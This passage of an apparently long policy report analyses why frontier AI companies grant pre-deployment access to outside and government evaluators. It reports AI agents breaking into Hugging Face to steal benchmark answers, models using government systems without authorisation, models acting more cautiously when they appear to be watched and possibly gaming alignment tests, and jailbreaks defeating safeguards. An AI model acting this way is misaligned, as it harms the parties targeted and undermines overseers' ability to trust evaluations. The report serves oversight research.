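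Government pressure may still have helped. In June 2024 Anthropic said that UK AISI had tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and shared the results with the American institute. The two institutes had agreed that April to work together. By the end of its first year, UK AISI had published results on four models and carried out "several pre-deployment tests".

### The Seoul commitments

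Sixteen companies, including Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They agreed that their risk assessments should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", including evaluations by their home governments. They also agreed to explain "how, if at all" outsiders took part in assessing risk.

Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies still provide for outside evaluation "as appropriate", and California's SB 53 later legally required something close to the second promise.

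The companies also promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Google, Meta and xAI each published a framework, a draft or a new version in the first half of that month. Companies tend to publish such documents around the dates of laws, but they also did so around this deadline, which had no legal force. A document's timing is therefore weak evidence that a law in particular prompted it.

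### The American agreements and the first joint tests

On 29 August 2024 the American institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The institute would work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements.

The first joint test covered the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October. The institutes tested it in four areas and published their findings in November:

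- **Biology.** They measured how well the model handled research tasks, including with the help of specialist software.
- **Cyberattack.** The American institute gave the model 40 public hacking challenges. It solved 32.5 per cent, slightly fewer than the best comparison model, at 35 per cent.
- **Software and AI development.** In one set of tasks the model had to improve other machine-learning models. On a scale where 100 per cent was the best human improvement, it averaged 57 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for the best comparison model.
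- **Safeguards.** Publicly known jailbreaks got past the version of the safeguards that the American institute tested in most cases.

The safeguards finding was the most worrying of the four, though the institutes noted that other companies' models had similar weaknesses. Neither institute had the power to delay a launch because of it.

The o1 test, published in December, covered the first three areas but not safeguards. The model solved 45 per cent of the same 40 hacking challenges, including three cryptography problems that no comparison model had solved. Both reports called their findings preliminary. They compared each model with earlier ones but did not assess whether it was safe to release.

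### How many models have the institutes tested?

UK AISI said in December 2025 that it had tested more than 30 models since November 2023. CAISI said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations.

One institute counts models and the other counts evaluations, so these totals do not show that CAISI has done more. Both totals also include tests after release. For example, CAISI has evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it could do without an agreement because anyone can download them.

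### CAISI's agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover joint research and the evaluation of models before and after release. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. This is deeper access than ARC had to GPT-4 in 2023, though NIST does not mention any access to a model's internals. Experts from across the government can take part in the testing and give feedback through a joint task force.

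The announcement describes the results as "driving voluntary product improvements". It mentions no duty to submit every model, no power to block a release and no penalty for withdrawing. A company that refused would mainly lose CAISI's help, including tests in classified settings that a private evaluator could not offer.

### Thirty days' access under the June order

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had raised alarm about models that find software flaws. The order gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides this using classified tests of the model's cyber capabilities. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access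 before release and help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* allows the government access "up to 30 days" before the developer releases the model to those partners. Public release may come much later, so the government could see a model well over a month before the public does. But 30 days is a maximum, and a company that gave two days would still be within the order.

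An earlier draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days. The White House withdrew it on 21 May after Trump reportedly worried that it would hold American companies back in competition with Chinese ones, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Even the shorter period is longer than the three working days UK AISI had with Claude Opus 4.6.

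The order says that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It attaches no penalty to staying out, but lawyers have identified several possible costs:

- **Government business.** Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, warn that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources or being chosen as trusted partners.
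- **Later rules.** Arnold & Porter note that the order's silence on non-participation leaves agencies room to create incentives, and that voluntary standards may become requirements in procurement or future regulation.
- **Existing powers.** Wilson Sonsini point out that the president can still demand information from companies, as President Biden did under the Defense Production Act. The order also leaves export controls untouched.

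Export controls could also give companies a reason not to take part. Wilson Sonsini considers a model that the NSA designates for its cyber abilities a strong candidate for such controls, and thinks the developer would have little chance to challenge a designation based on classified evidence.

### A framework the public cannot read

The White House said it had finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is not classified, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). Only companies that take part in the process receive details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished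 on 10 September, when CBS News released *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Reports differ on how much the companies knew in advance. Constantin writes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, while Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that those three companies and Meta had not seen the details just before a briefing on 4 August. Both could be true if the draft had since changed. Semafor also expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. If it does, the order mostly formalised existing tests, though it may have made them longer.

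Smaller developers have a harder choice because they may have to decide whether to join a scheme they have not read. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that critics are concerned that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

Officials also told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the Wall Street Journal. A lack of published government tests after June 2026 is therefore very poor evidence that testing stopped. OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra includes results from five outside evaluators. CAISI is not one of them, but it or the NSA may still have tested the model.

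### The White House Accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check it too, and have an independent board committee oversee everyone involved.

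The third layer has outsiders assess a company's controls, so, like the Illinois audit, it would not necessarily add any pre-deployment evaluations.

The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. A company that signs but does nothing risks embarrassment and the government's displeasure. In principle, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could also act against a company that misled customers about its safety promises, but Trump did not mention the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. The six signatories do not include Microsoft or Amazon, which both made the 2023 commitments.

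In December, the signatories agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the January date, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that they must announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of December, but that the auditors have no deadline to finish, so a signed contract would be enough to meet the hiring deadline.

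These auditors would still start work a year before Illinois requires any. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised embedded assessments before they signed, so the Accord adds less to their commitments than to those of the other signatories. Whom Meta and xAI hire, and whether they publish the names, will be more informative.

### Does government testing follow the agreements?

If agreements cause testing, a government institute should start testing a company's models soon after the company signs one. For each company, the table compares the date of its American agreement with the date of the first American government test of its models, according to the public records used here.

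| Company | Agreement announced | First test by the American institute | Time to that model's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | August 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | Just under 8 weeks |
| OpenAI | August 2024 | o1, December 2024 | About 14 weeks |
| Google DeepMind | May 2026 | None identified | – |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | None identified | – |
| xAI | May 2026 | None identified | – |
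| Meta | None found | None identified | – |

The first two rows fit the prediction well. OpenAI may have moved even faster than the table shows. It launched o1-preview two weeks after the agreement, and said then that it had begun giving both institutes early access to a research version. After Trump took office, both companies kept giving the American institute access to their models, including o3, GPT-5 and two Claude Opus models.

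The May 2026 agreements are too recent to judge, and CAISI's reported pause in publishing began only weeks later. Some of CAISI's 40 evaluations could have covered Google's or xAI's models before those companies signed.

Meta and xAI both backed the testing plan at Bletchley and signed the pledge in Seoul, but neither named a government tester for Llama 4 or Grok-4 in 2025. Google DeepMind had let UK AISI test a model by spring 2024. In November 2025 it listed the institute among those with early access to Gemini 3, one of the few times it has named an outside tester. Google's case suggests that a company can work with one government for years without a public agreement with another.

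It is harder to know whether the agreements made OpenAI and Anthropic more willing to be tested. Both had let ARC test their models before any government asked, and UK AISI had tested a Claude model two months before Anthropic signed its US agreement. The most cooperative companies may have signed first. But government testing was possible only because governments had hired testers. On the narrower count, the number of outside evaluators rose from one for GPT-4 to six for GPT-5, and the two institutes were two of the five added.

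### A request, or a threat of law?

A request counts as a separate cause if the company would have agreed even with no prospect of a law. It is doubtful that companies would have done so in 2023 and 2024. The White House commitments were to last until regulations covering much the same issues took effect, and President Biden followed them three months later with Executive Order 14110. The American agreements came in the same week that California's legislature passed SB 1047, which OpenAI had opposed. Sam Altman welcomed his company's agreement and said it was important for this to happen at the national level. OpenAI may have hoped that voluntary federal testing would weaken the case for a state law.

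Britain's request also came with the prospect of a law at first. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a planned bill would make companies' voluntary agreements legally binding. The government then delayed the bill, but UK AISI kept testing new models from OpenAI and Anthropic through 2025. In the United States, Trump revoked Biden's order and resisted new rules, yet CAISI kept its access and later gained three more partners. If companies had given governments access mainly to avoid legislation, they should have reduced it as the threat receded. The number of tests did not fall, though European and US state laws were still approaching.

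The Trump administration still has other leverage. It buys AI, controls exports and influences which partners get new models early, so a company has reasons to cooperate even if it expects no testing law. The Accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations. The signatories read the Accord differently from one of the president's advisers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, thought Sacks was treating the work as finished.

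Ten days after the signing, the administration's tone hardened. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had used government systems without authorisation, the White House's AI task force told all AI companies to report such incidents immediately. The task force said this was "not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). It cited the president's agreement with the companies and told them to honour their "obligations", but named no penalty. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the directive a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

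The directive covers incidents and does not require outside testing, but it shows how quickly officials can start treating a voluntary agreement as a duty. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force has also commissioned a report on AI risk, including the control and accountability of models, and has 120 days to work out how the government should respond to AI. Companies deciding in late 2026 whether to accept a request therefore have to consider whether it might become a legal requirement, which makes requests harder to distinguish from threats of law than they were in 2025.

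The best evidence that requests had an effect of their own comes from 2025, when government testing continued while both governments were backing away from legislation. But their influence is limited. Anthropic reportedly kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI in September 2026, and the British government had no legal power to require access.

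## How much came from stronger models, incidents and the companies' own interests?

Neither laws nor government requests explain why OpenAI brought in ARC before it released GPT-4, or why OpenAI and Anthropic have given outsiders so much more access than their rivals have. Other possible causes are that models became more dangerous, that incidents occurred, that more evaluators became available, or that companies expected to benefit from being tested.

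### Biology thresholds in 2025

Most developers' safety frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous skill at which the company promises stronger safeguards. If stronger models drove outside testing, tests should have increased as models neared a threshold, mainly in the field that threshold covers.

Models neared the biology thresholds first. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as "High" capability in biology as a precaution, and in August it did the same with GPT-5.

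OpenAI's use of outsiders fits these dates well. It named five testers for o3 in April and nine for GPT-5. Of the four it added, SecureBio specialises in biology, while Gray Swan and FAR.AI attack safeguards, which matter more once a company thinks a model could be dangerous without them. The fourth, Microsoft, did broader testing that has no obvious link to the threshold. OpenAI also describes a panel of biology experts that worked on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, the first two launches at the High level.

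The outside review of gpt-oss has the most direct link to a threshold, because it concerned whether a malicious user could train the model to High capability in biology or cyberattack.

But the thresholds can explain only the last part of the growth. ARC tested GPT-4 before any developer had published a safety framework. METR resumed its reports in August 2024, and the two government institutes tested o1 that December, months before OpenAI treated any model as High in biology.

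### Claude Mythos Preview and cyberattack

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. Any count of tests before public release leaves out a model that is never publicly released, even if many outsiders examine it.

Some critics saw the restricted release as a way to avoid scrutiny. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, noted that Anthropic gave no false-positive rates and no comparison with existing security tools. In the AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she argues that withholding the model served the company's image and made its claims harder for experts to validate. Ajder, another commentator quoted there, thought the claims were substantial and not "security theatre".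 Anthropic could still give the model to evaluators it chose, but other researchers had to rely on what those evaluators and the company published.

Governments reacted quickly to Mythos. CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, and President Trump signed the order on early government access in June. Stronger models probably did increase outside access here, but through government requests.

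Companies did not bring in more outside testers on their own as their models' cyber capabilities grew. GPT-6 Astra solved more than twice as many of Irregular's hacking challenges as its predecessor, but it apparently had no more outside testers than GPT-5. Anthropic reportedly declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

Stronger models better explain the change in the depth of outside testing. Anthropic wrote in October 2026 that more powerful models had required more challenging risk assessments. It said it could not publish all the evidence because some would help malicious actors or reveal commercial information, so it was sharing more of the evidence with evaluators instead.

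Capable models can also make ordinary tests less informative. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August study in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously, with longer and more critical reasoning. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the behaviour harder to spot. Evaluators therefore have a reason to ask for training records and logs of real use, which they can get only from inside a company.

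### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. It urged developers to log such cases and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

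OpenAI then let METR and Redwood Research investigate on site, and published its own report the same day as theirs (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

On 12 September, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down and said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. They would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically fast since roughly the summer. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, attributes Amodei's change of mind to AI systems helping to build their successors and to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports already ran to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded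 that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

Sam Altman made a similar promise within days. Charnock and colleagues note that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also expressed general support. Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models, but neither he nor Nadella made a commitment like Amodei's.

The incident explains OpenAI's change better than Anthropic's. OpenAI's first known embedded assessment by outsiders was an investigation of the break-in. Anthropic had hosted a METR employee in March, about four months before the break-in. The two companies had also nearly agreed to test each other's models, apparently before the incidents, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*.

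The incident may have influenced what evaluators tested more than how many evaluators OpenAI used. UK AISI's new test for Astra, in which a model could attack outsiders to complete a hacking exercise, closely resembles the break-in. But most of the growth in named testers came before August 2025, so an incident in 2026 cannot have caused it. OpenAI didn't cite any incident as a reason when it described its outside testing in November 2025.

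Amodei's pledge also gave evaluators the new job of checking that a company was really slowing down. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators at OpenAI, doubts that they can do this yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify, and that a model may do well on alignment tests because it learned in training to game them.

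### More evaluators, with tests ready to run

ARC Evals was the only named outside evaluator in early 2023. By the time OpenAI released GPT-5, it could choose from several private organisations and two government institutes, many of which had already built their tests. In spring 2025, METR published its time-horizon measure and SecureBio published its virology exam, and OpenAI used both for GPT-5 a few months later. Such tests can take thousands of hours to develop but far less time to run on the next model. SecureBio used its exam again for Astra.

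Still, a shortage of evaluators does not explain the low numbers in 2024. METR existed throughout the 17-month gap in its reports, and a SecureBio employee wrote that year that the organisation wanted to test models before release. Google, Meta and xAI could have approached the same evaluators as OpenAI. Companies still had to want the tests, even though a larger supply of evaluators made it possible to test GPT-5 in many fields at once.

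Evaluators became scarcer relative to demand in autumn 2026. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. METR now has six employees with access inside Anthropic and two assessments to run at OpenAI. These commitments may be one reason it published only two reports on individual models in 2026.

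New suppliers are trying to meet the need for outside testing. Curi reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) that some White House officials and AI executives consider the established evaluators too close to the leading companies. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, and an Anthropic employee has moved to METR. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials point out that the research community has always been small and that people who have worked at a frontier developer are well placed to judge its models.

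Consultancies have fewer of these personal ties but may have commercial ones. Anthropic will pay Accenture to embed evaluators, although Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic is also in early talks with several other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face.

### The reasons companies give

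OpenAI says outside assessments guard against blind spots and "self-confirmation", bring in methods its own staff lack, and build trust in its safety claims. It offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results.

Good evidence supports the first two reasons. OpenAI changed its safeguards after outsiders attacked ChatGPT's connectors, and METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring that the company had missed. But Meta and xAI would benefit just as much from this kind of testing, so these reasons do not explain why some companies use outsiders much more than others.

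Trust may explain more of the difference. Brundage and colleagues point out that doubts about whether an AI system is trustworthy can discourage people from deploying it, even where it would help. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, often to businesses that need reassurance, and a report by a respected evaluator can help provide it. Meta let anyone download Llama 4 for free, so it had less to gain from such a report, at least in sales.

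Whether a company names its outside testers is a clue to why it uses them. A test by an unnamed organisation does little for a company's reputation, but it can still reveal a dangerous flaw. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 had unnamed testers, which fits a search for expertise better than one for publicity.

### What critics think companies gain

Critics say outside evaluation gives companies a reputation for safety while requiring little of them. Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* says evaluations have succeeded politically partly because they seem scientifically neutral and place a light burden on industry, as long as the requirements stay modest. Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence argue that evaluators let companies carry on until somebody proves a model dangerous, when the companies should have to prove it safe. Others reply that having evaluators already at work makes it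 easier to pass a law, as happened with the Illinois audit requirement.

Companies that already host evaluators may also want to shape the rules for everyone. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation, including mandatory outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and listed steps Anthropic had already taken towards them. Complying with such a law would be easier for Anthropic than for a rival with no evaluators in place. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticised an earlier, leaked draft bill by the company, arguing that it would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

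The leading companies disagree on how much the law should require. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports a dispute over a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. The companies would have less reason to argue about how often outside evaluation should happen if they supported it only to look responsible.

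Money could also have influenced the timing of the September pledges. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to letting the industry regulate itself and noted that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Anthropic went public on 19 November, ten weeks after the pledge, so investors had reason to care about its reputation. But the company had been working with METR for about a year on reviews of its risk reports, and some of METR's published reviews were unflattering.

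The best-documented conflict of interest is over control of the results. In September Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". Anthropic and OpenAI then both sought significant control over publication, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), which cites two people familiar with the talks. Reuters published its report on 13 October. Two days later, Anthropic announced an arrangement with METR that limits redactions to agreed categories. METR may have negotiated better terms during the talks, or the companies may have asked for more control than they expected to get.

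Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". She called placing auditors alongside employees a recipe for "cultural capture". Chiodo similarly said that auditors who join the staff for Friday drinks find it harder to criticise people who have become almost friends.

A week after Anthropic's announcement, Aswad (2026) questioned in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether the company's approach would create meaningful oversight. METR's two publications of 5 November provide some evidence on this. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic's risk report, so the company probably did not control METR's conclusions, but Anthropic's redactions kept outsiders from checking much of the reasoning.

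### What holds testing back

Competition gives developers a reason not to wait for an evaluator. In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter asking for government help to pace AI development. They said no developer could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The same pressure applies, on a smaller scale, to delaying a launch for two more weeks of testing.

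The AI Security Institute considered one way round this: doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model similar to the one the company would release. It acknowledged that nobody had yet settled how similar the two must be, or how to validate the results. This matters because OpenAI's own hacking tests gave different results for the near-final and final versions of o1-preview.

Confidentiality is another obstacle, because the companies worry that embedded evaluators could take secrets to a rival. One of Reuters' sources said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If the second rule applied to whole organisations, METR could not work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the shortage of evaluators would worsen. Charnock and colleagues suggest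 protecting secrets by supervising evaluators, vetting them and making them wait before they join a competitor. They add that companies may fear evaluators will uncover improprieties that create legal or reputational risk. Clear procedures for publishing findings and redacting sensitive information could reduce that risk.

Testing also takes up the developer's staff time. Anthropic said that its early work with METR required significant science and engineering support. Someone familiar with that work blamed the rebuilding of Anthropic's systems at the time, and thought that giving an evaluator access should be easy once the new systems were in place. If so, most of the work comes at the start, and a company that has done it can invite the same evaluator back with little extra effort. That would help explain why OpenAI and Anthropic kept using outsiders while other companies hardly began.

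The industry's own guidance allows all these pressures to affect outside testing. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says developers "may engage" outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results, depending on the model, its use, the assessors' qualifications and the risk. A company in a hurry can use this flexibility to justify a short outside test or none.

### Comparing the explanations

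| Explanation | Does it fit when change came? | Does it fit which companies changed? |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger models | Well for biology in mid-2025 and for deeper access in 2026; poorly for 2023 and 2024 | Poorly, because the other developers' models improved too |
| Incidents | Well for OpenAI from July 2026; not at all for earlier growth | Partly, because OpenAI changed most after its own incident, but Anthropic had started earlier |
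| More evaluators | Fairly well for 2023 to 2025, but not for the gap in METR's reports | Poorly, because every developer could approach them |
| Companies' interests | Poorly before autumn 2026, because the benefits had existed all along | Best of the four, because OpenAI and Anthropic had the most to gain from trust and had already paid the set-up costs |

The companies' own interests best explain which of them gave outside testers access, although those interests are inferred from their businesses because none has published its internal reasoning. Stronger models and a larger supply of evaluators help explain why OpenAI's list grew in 2025 and why most of the additions were in biology and safeguards. None of the four explanations accounts for why METR's reports resumed in August 2024 rather than six months earlier. The timing may simply have depended on when a company's engineers could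 set up the access.
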